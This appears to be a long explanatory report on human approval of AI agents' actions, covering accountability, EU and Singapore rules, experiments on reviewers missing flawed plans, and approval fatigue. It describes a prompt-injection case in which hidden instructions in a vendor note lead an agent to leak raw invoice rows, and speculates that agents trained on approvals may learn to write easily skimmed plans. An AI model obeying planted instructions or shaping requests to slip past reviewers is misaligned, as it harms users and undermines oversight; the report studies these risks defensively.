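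Approval after execution comes too late to prevent harm, but a review can still help the owner recover lost money or improve the rules.

Running the check first also lets the owner concentrate on rules whose result is unknown and on matters that no rule covers, if the result lists which rules passed and which are unknown. But she may take a pass as a reason not to look closely, and approvers do miss errors.

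### Who answers for the action

When a payment goes wrong, the supplier, the bank or a court may want to know who was responsible. A recorded approval identifies someone who saw the plan and agreed to it. Companies already use sign-off this way. For example, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

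Wei You Pan, an executive at MongoDB, argues that a human checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, The Business Times). He adds that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls, because oversight is expensive. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one AI agent for banking customer service.

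Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the context and how autonomous the system is.

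Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each plan or action in advance. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exemptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review (2026) reports. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026) lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only pays a firm's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

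In Singapore, MAS has addressed agents more directly, but it doesn't require a person to approve every plan either. Its July 2026 paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decisions and their execution. No action would go ahead until the agent had declared it and the checkpoint had authorised and assessed it. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also covers when to trigger human review and how to record decisions, for agents that make payments or submit trading orders, among others. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

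MAS set out supervisory expectations in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* of October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and include human oversight among the controls that an institution should match to its risks. The first phase starts in October 2027. MAS will consult the industry that year on whether agents need more guidance (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Institutions have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on human control (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026). They must also keep an inventory of their AI systems that names the people accountable, and they remain accountable for AI that another company built.

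In its general framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person may absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

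The bookkeeper could easily end up in this position. Suppose she has five minutes to approve eleven payments, and the screen shows the suppliers' names but not their bank accounts. She approves a fraudulent invoice in a real supplier's name, and the record shows that a person authorised it. But she could not have seen what was wrong, and someone else had decided what the screen showed and how much time she had.

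The case for accountability survives Elish's objection, but an approval alone doesn't prove that the approver is responsible. The bookkeeper is fairly answerable for the payment only if she had the relevant information, enough time to read it and the power to refuse. Otherwise, responsibility belongs with whoever chose the rules, the approval screen and the workload. Blaming her would also leave the same problem for the next approver.

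The MAS guidelines avoid part of this problem, because the institution remains accountable no matter who approved the payment. But it could still blame the approver internally. A record of what she saw, including the validation result, would help show whether she had a real chance of stopping the payment.

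## How well do people judge what they are asked to approve?

Even people who are paying attention approve many harmful actions and trust many faulty plans. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and still approved 24% when they saw a much fuller one. In another experiment, most people trusted a plan that never worked.

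### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent better when they take part in its work. The results cover 248 people recruited through an online platform, who each supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the agent's six plans were good and three had a flaw.

Some people could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it as written. When the agent began work, some people saw each action and could accept it, comment on it or replace it. For the others, the actions ran automatically. These two differences made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

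Each person also said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. An answer counted as right if the person trusted a plan the researchers had rated as perfect, or distrusted one the researchers hadn't. On average, about 50% of the answers were right in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 50%, and most people came close to trusting every plan. They were right about the good plans 75–97% of the time, but about the flawed ones only 3–27%.

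This scoring makes people look worse than they were, because some of the flawed plans worked. When the plan for paying a credit card bill ran automatically, it gave the correct result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome.

The currency task is a fairer test. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89% and 80% of people trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but a newcomer could easily forget it.

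The next table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result:

| Task and original plan | Plan accepted, actions automatic | Plan accepted, actions reviewed | Plan editable, actions automatic | Plan editable, actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair booking (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
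| Alarm setting (good) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (good) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (good) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

A few people fixed the currency plan by editing it, but others made the alarm plan worse. On the researchers' five-point scale, the alarm plan's quality fell from 5.0 to an average of 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other.

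Reviewing the actions helped most with the trip. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could see this mistake when the agent proposed the itinerary, but not when they read the plan. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who reviewed the actions got a wrong result.

Taking part also had a cost. It increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence, but their trust was no more accurate.

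The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, so its failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The finding about people may stay relevant for longer. He, Demartini and Gadiraju think the plans misled people because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user requested. Newer models make fewer mistakes but also write more convincing plans, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

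### What people go by

People often judge an agent's work by whether its approach seems reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They mostly reviewed finished answers rather than requests for approval, but like people approving requests, they had to decide from a record of steps whether the agent was right.

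In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and made an estimate. Three people noticed this, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, someone read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

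In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps had seemed logical. But an agent can carry out a sensible step badly, for example by reading a price from the wrong page.

People do much better when a failure is visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. The programmers readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

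When approval follows an automated check, the verifier has already stopped many of the obvious faults, so the harmful requests that still reach the bookkeeper will tend to have nothing visibly wrong with them.

People also seem to judge an action by how useful it looks rather than by whether they asked for it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people in one group had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, but also 40.3% of those that went beyond it (96 of 238).

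Their answers varied widely with the action. Of the 34, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. About 35% allowed it to read private messages, and the same share allowed it to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Users are entitled to add a phone call to the task by approving it. Reading private messages is harder to justify for a trip. The simulation also used no real accounts, so people had less reason to be careful than they would with their own.

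Another group first set general rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, and it provides no evidence that setting rules beforehand made people stricter.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on 16 kinds of manipulative web design in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Human supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it took mental effort and narrowed the supervisors' attention.

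### Does a better display help?

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed the main steps. A short text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

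The flowchart may have done worst because it drew attention to the steps, which often looked reasonable. However, each design used different tasks, and some may have been easier. The specification also took the most time, about nine minutes for each wrong answer.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshots and parts of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong.

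Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the original log to 77.1% with the new display, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the original log. But people who missed an error were more confident that they were right when they used the new display, with an average confidence of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the original log. These figures are rough because the study had only 12 people, and the data are also consistent with no saving in time.

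Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that prominent marks in the new display may have encouraged false confidence. The display marked each requirement as met (a green check mark), unknown (a yellow question mark) or contradicted by the evidence (a red cross). These marks followed the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. One participant said the check mark made the system seem 100% confident. The study can't confirm that the marks caused part of the extra confidence, because the new display also added links, highlights and a summary.

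An approval request that shows a verifier's pass as a green mark could have the same effect. A verifier that doesn't rely on the agent's account gives better evidence than the agent's report, but a pass still covers only the rules it checks. The owner might see green marks for "supplier on the list" and "total under 10,000" and assume that the payment for the broken chairs is fine too. It would be safer to state what the verifier checked and to show unknown results as prominently as passes.

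### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Some requests look harmless because the reason to reject them lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example that also involves invoices:

1. A user has an agent reconcile the invoices from suppliers, and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only summary totals.
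2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks the user to approve sending report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The user couldn't tell that the file contains exactly what she wanted to keep private unless she knew how the agent made it.

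Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to display such cases to the user. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. It also shows, in effect, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It leaves the user to decide whether this breaks the restriction.

The researchers compared the ledger with three other displays, assigning 20 unpaid volunteers to each of the four. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

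| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

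Showing more facts lowered the miss rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 55.0% to 32.5%. Reorganising the same facts into a ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, the estimated reduction from reorganising was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore be no better than a complete log at preventing misses, though people decided somewhat faster with it.

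The fuller displays also made people a little more cautious overall. From the first display to the last, approvals of harmless requests fell by 5.9 points and approvals of unsafe requests fell by 30.8 points, so people mostly got better at telling the two apart.

The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

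At the median speeds, the bookkeeper would need about three minutes to review eleven payments with the short description and about six with the ledger. If she has only five minutes, the ledger won't help much unless she also gets more time or fewer requests.

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so reviewers had good reason to look closely. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the ledger's error rates stayed the same, reviewers would stop about 8 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones. People who saw so few real problems would probably start to approve requests more readily and so miss more of the harmful ones. The figures in the table are therefore likely to be better than a firm could expect in daily work.

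### What a request should show

Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four principles, which could apply to most approval requests:

1. Show the person's own restriction in their original words. People may otherwise judge an action by whether it looks useful, as they seem to have done in Yan's experiment.
2. Show the exact action. For a payment, this means the payee, the account and the amount. These details should come from the software that will carry out the action, not from the agent's description of it.
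3. State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps that matter to it.
4. Link each statement to the evidence for it, and say so where evidence is missing.

A fraudulent invoice may use a listed supplier's name but a different bank account. If the approval request shows the account number, the bookkeeper could compare it with earlier payments, but she probably won't do this for every invoice. The request could instead show that the firm has never paid this account and link to the supplier's last three payments, which would give her a specific reason to call the supplier.

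The evidence is stronger for some of these principles than for others. Adding the exact action lowered the miss rate by 11.7 points. Adding the restriction and the log together lowered it by another 10.8 points, but the experiment can't isolate the restriction's share. The links and the statement of combined effect were part of the reorganisation, whose benefit is uncertain.

Reports of real accidents give some further support for showing users what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. Some commands were long and hard to read, but a short one can be just as unhelpful. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

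Software professionals also want to know whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports interviews and a survey. An approval request could easily include whether the action can be undone. If the bookkeeper reads "You can cancel this payment until 5 p.m.", she knows how much care the decision needs.

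A statement of the combined effect can be wrong, and a person who relies on it may approve something harmful. The ledger takes its facts from software that records what the agent did, which is safer than letting the agent describe its own work, but that software can also miss things. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers would notice a false or incomplete statement, and they recommend testing this next.

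### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to interrupt people or ask them a question before they can approve. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. When an alert interrupted their work, 25.0% noticed a problem, compared with 8.6% when they had seen a single notice at the start.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking reviewers questions about an agent's plan. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. A second group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered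 both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

Asking about assumptions did the most to keep people from accepting faulty work, and it didn't add to their mental workload. Asking both questions had no clear benefit and may have made things worse. For the invoice plan, the owner might have to say what the payment step assumes about the goods. Answering that it assumes they arrived in good condition might remind her of the broken chairs.

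Participants still rated the second question, about what would happen if a step changed or failed, as more helpful. A company that chose its approval screen by asking users what they liked could end up with the less effective question.

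## How does approval fatigue weaken the check?

People become less likely to stop a harmful action as they answer more approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. People failed to block most dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue explains only part of what approvers miss.

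### Why attention falls

Suppose the firm has grown and its agent now asks the bookkeeper to approve 60 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. Habituation, tiredness, interruptions and learned trust can reduce her attention. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Habituation comes from repetition. Every payment request appears in the same box and the approver clicks the same button, so after a few weeks she may click before reading the payee's name.

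An approver tires over the day, and by late afternoon may not bother to compare account numbers even when a request looks unusual. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses in children's hospitals responded to monitor alarms differently depending on how long they had been working and how tired they were. But fewer than 1% of the alarms in that study needed action, according to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), so the nurses also had good reason to expect a false alarm.

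Approval requests can also interrupt other work. If a request arrives while the bookkeeper is preparing a tax return, she has to put the return aside, remember what she knows about the supplier, decide, and find her place again. Clicking "approve" at once gets her back to work soonest. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed badly timed alerts quickly. One had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose and didn't want to update the resuscitation details just then.

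Learned trust is the expectation that the next request will be harmless because the last 500 were. This inference is reasonable and can justify checking less. In the experiment on the Cumulative Consent Ledger, people took about 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, the bookkeeper would need more than nine hours to check 1,000 requests, perhaps to find a single fraud. But her experience covers only ordinary requests, so it is a poor guide when the agent starts a new kind of task or when a fraudster makes an invoice look like the previous 500.

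Shorter shifts and regular breaks deal with only one of the four causes, tiredness. If the bookkeeper came back from a two-week holiday, she would be rested, and her habit of clicking might be a little weaker. But the requests would still interrupt her other work, and the long run of harmless ones would still be her best evidence about the next one.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

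In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software reminded them about matters such as vaccinations and warned them about dangerous drug combinations. Accepting a reminder meant acting on it, so the worry was a low acceptance rate, whereas with an agent's requests the worry is that people accept too much.

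Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians accept fewer reminders. If clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative reminders. If they became desensitised, they would respond well to a new reminder at first and then less and less.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 14% with one more reminder per visit. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

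Responses to new reminders didn't decline over time. This is evidence against simple desensitisation, but it comes from only six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The workload result doesn't rule out tiredness, because visits per year are a poor measure of how tired a doctor is at the end of a particular day.

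The results suggest that uninformative requests weaken the check more than a heavy workload does. These are only associations, though, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

### Consent dialogs, browser warnings and hospital alarms

People can develop a habit of approving from other software and bring it to an agent. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or its button text made clear that the decision was voluntary. They were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those. People may therefore approve even a new agent's first request out of habit.

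Browser warnings show how much responses can vary. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings that people saw during normal browsing in 2013. The table shows how often people ignored the warning and continued to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
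| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work well. Most people heeded five of the six warnings, and the 70% figure applies only to the sixth.

The researchers thought the design of the warnings explained some of the gap between Firefox's 33% and Chrome's 70%, but they also found other possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so users had no chance to heed a warning there. The blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference.

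People also clicked through warnings more often where false alarms were more common. Nearly all the warnings about harmful software and fake sites were correct, but a harmless fault, such as a badly configured server, could trigger a warning about a site's identity. In Chrome, people ignored the most common type of identity warning most often (81.8%, compared with 57.4% for an expired certificate), and they clicked through it faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as consistent with warning fatigue. Expired certificates may also have surprised people more, because they often appear on sites that used to work.

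Extra clicks didn't seem to deter many people from passing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to pass a warning about harmful software and Firefox only one, yet more people continued in Chrome. Of the people who made the first two clicks to pass Firefox's identity warning, 84% also made the third. Asking the bookkeeper "Are you sure?" after she has clicked "approve" would probably achieve little. People opened Chrome's explanation of the problem in only 1.6% of cases, so an approval request should show a new bank account number directly, not behind a link.

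Hospital staff seem to prioritize alarms marked as serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments had one about every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. When alarms became more frequent, staff slowed down mainly on the low-severity ones. About 128 more alarms per hour delayed the confirmation of a high-severity alarm by one second, while fewer than five more caused the same delay for a low-severity alarm.

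These confirmation times are only a rough measure of attention, because staff can confirm an alarm quickly and still treat the patient incorrectly. The staff also had a ranking to go by, and a permission prompt that shows only a raw command doesn't provide one.

### What an approval rate of 97% means

Anthropic published its evidence on approval fatigue in August 2026, when it announced that a model would review Claude Code's actions by default. The company therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, but it also has real usage data that few others have.

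Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March. The share they rejected therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured both figures in the same way. Some users also switched to automated review between the two measurements, so the later figure may describe a different group of users.

Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people are clicking without reading, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. Both reject 20 harmless requests because they want something done differently. One stops every harmful request and the other stops only one:

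| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.0% |
| Inattentive approver | 1 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.9% |

The two people's approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, although one catches every harmful request and the other misses 90% of them. Telling the two people apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

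Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans. They probably do, since a plan arrives before the work starts and the user has often asked for it. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, such as a different library or fewer edited files, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, most people trusted flawed plans.

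### The test with 1,053 people

The tester study avoids the problem with approval rates because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

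Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline from about 17% to about 5% fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If people who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, the late group would include more of them, and the decline would look steeper than it was for any one person. The study also can't separate the effects of habituation, tiredness and trust, because 50 harmless prompts could produce all three at once.

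Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had done as well, the overall miss rate would have been about 83% instead of 86.4%. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking, as Böhme and Köpsell's users seem to have had. They may also not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment.

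That last possibility could make people's performance look much worse than it is at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt found a similar problem in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In those studies, 55–80% of people continued past a Firefox warning, while only 33% ignored a similar one in real use. In one of the studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made some of them more careful.

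A programmer working on her own project would probably block more than 13.6% of such commands, but no one has measured how many more. She would have to block far more of them before anyone could rely on her as the only check.

### Switching the prompts off

Some people respond to too many approval requests by turning them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can also delete files or send data. These groups total 48%, so it seems that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, though only about half did if the 5% and 43% are shares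 of users with rules rather than of all active users.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts that people still see, not the actions that no longer trigger one. A user who has allowed every Python program to run without a prompt could reject most of the few prompts that remain and still be exposed to a great deal of harm.

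Some of these choices carry little risk. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" for the command that runs her tests gives up little oversight, and one who turns off prompts may be working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do limited damage. Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases from riskier ones. But at least one company, the payroll firm Gusto, blamed fatigue, telling Anthropic that too many permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

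A broad rule can also outlast the fatigue that led to it. If the bookkeeper tells the agent at the end of a long day to stop asking about listed suppliers, it won't ask her about a fraudulent invoice from one of them next month, even if she is rested by then.

### More trust, less checking

People can also check less as they get used to a tool, even if they intend to be careful. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people from an industry research lab revised plans for a group of specialised agents. Each plan appeared as a diagram of linked steps, which people could edit by hand or have a language model change by rewriting all or part of the plan, or by splitting and merging steps. Each person worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, and started from a plan that could contain errors. The study took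 each person between 70 and 171 minutes.

The participants knew language models well and said they usually verified what a model told them (5.3 on a seven-point scale). Early on, they often recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps. Later, as they grew tired and hurried to finish, they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

The average trust score was 3.6 before the study and 5.5 after it, but the two scores come from different questions. People first rated how much they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted the model to split and merge steps appropriately. Someone could give the second a higher score without their trust having increased.

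The decline in checking is more convincing, though the researchers observed it without counting how often people checked. The study can't show whether growing trust caused the decline, because it had only 13 participants, no group that took breaks, and nothing at stake if an answer was wrong. Tiredness and impatience would be enough to explain it.

Over months, people may also lose the knowledge they need to check an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation": as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when something goes wrong. A bookkeeper who has only approved payments for a year may no longer remember what a normal electricity bill looks like, and rest would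 not restore that knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on people's approvals, a tired person's careless "yes" counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which people approve even more readily. They infer this from how such training works and don't report a case of it happening. Their evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from other kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, so it is unknown how quickly it affects people who approve agents' actions.

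### Fewer requests

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. If a verifier could release 800 harmless requests out of the 1,000 in the earlier example, the bookkeeper would see only 200, and the 10 harmful ones would make up 5% of what she sees instead of 1%. She would have more time for each request, fewer interruptions and better reason to expect a problem.

This works only if the released requests really are harmless, since she will never see them. Deciding which requests to drop is hard, and an agent that rarely asks can still ask about the wrong things.

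Evidence that people pay more attention when they get fewer requests is weak. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after a hospital removed the irrelevant ones. That share would have fallen even if clinicians were no more attentive, because the hospital had removed alerts they were right to override. A better test would count how many important alerts clinicians missed before and after the change.

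Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which an agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and then asks for one decision on all the changes. The bookkeeper could see the eleven payments side by side and notice that two went to the same account. But if one button approves all eleven, she could easily approve one bad payment along with ten good ones. A batch is safer if she can remove individual payments and anything unusual appears at the top.

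To reduce tiredness, Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. To preserve skill, they suggest that people regularly do the work themselves, so the bookkeeper might process one week's invoices by hand every few months. They also advise against targets that reward people for how many approvals they complete. A small firm with one bookkeeper can't do all of this, and breaks alone would leave habituation and learned trust largely unchanged.

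### Planted errors

A firm can test whether its approvers are paying attention by planting known errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that an approver who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic used the same idea in its tester study, planting one command per person.

The owner could, for example, add 20 fake fraudulent invoices over three months and make sure that approving one never sends any money. If the bookkeeper stops 17 of them, she misses roughly 15% of that kind of fraud, which the owner couldn't have learned from her approval rate. She would also see fraud more often, which should counteract some of the trust she has learned from harmless requests.

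This takes her time, and the result depends on the fakes resembling real fraud. If they are too obvious, she will do well on the test and still miss real fraud. People may also learn to look for the test rather than for fraud. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge approvers' performance.

### Making approvers think first

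Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to make people think before they approve. In the first, called pre-commitment, an approver records her own view or decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. The bookkeeper might note which of the month's invoices she would pay and which she would question before she sees the agent's list. This should make her less likely to accept the agent's choices just because she saw them first, and it leaves a record that the firm can compare with her final decision. However, she has to do part of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

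Another option is to ask the approver a question at an important moment, such as what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. This takes less time, but by then the approver has already seen the agent's plan.

Mitchell and colleagues don't test either method. The closest test with agents' plans is the experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, in which asking about a step's assumptions worked best. This is encouraging for the second method, but each person reviewed only a handful of plans, most of which contained an error. The experiment didn't measure how well people would answer the question after 49 harmless requests. It also didn't test pre-commitment, since people saw the plan before they answered.

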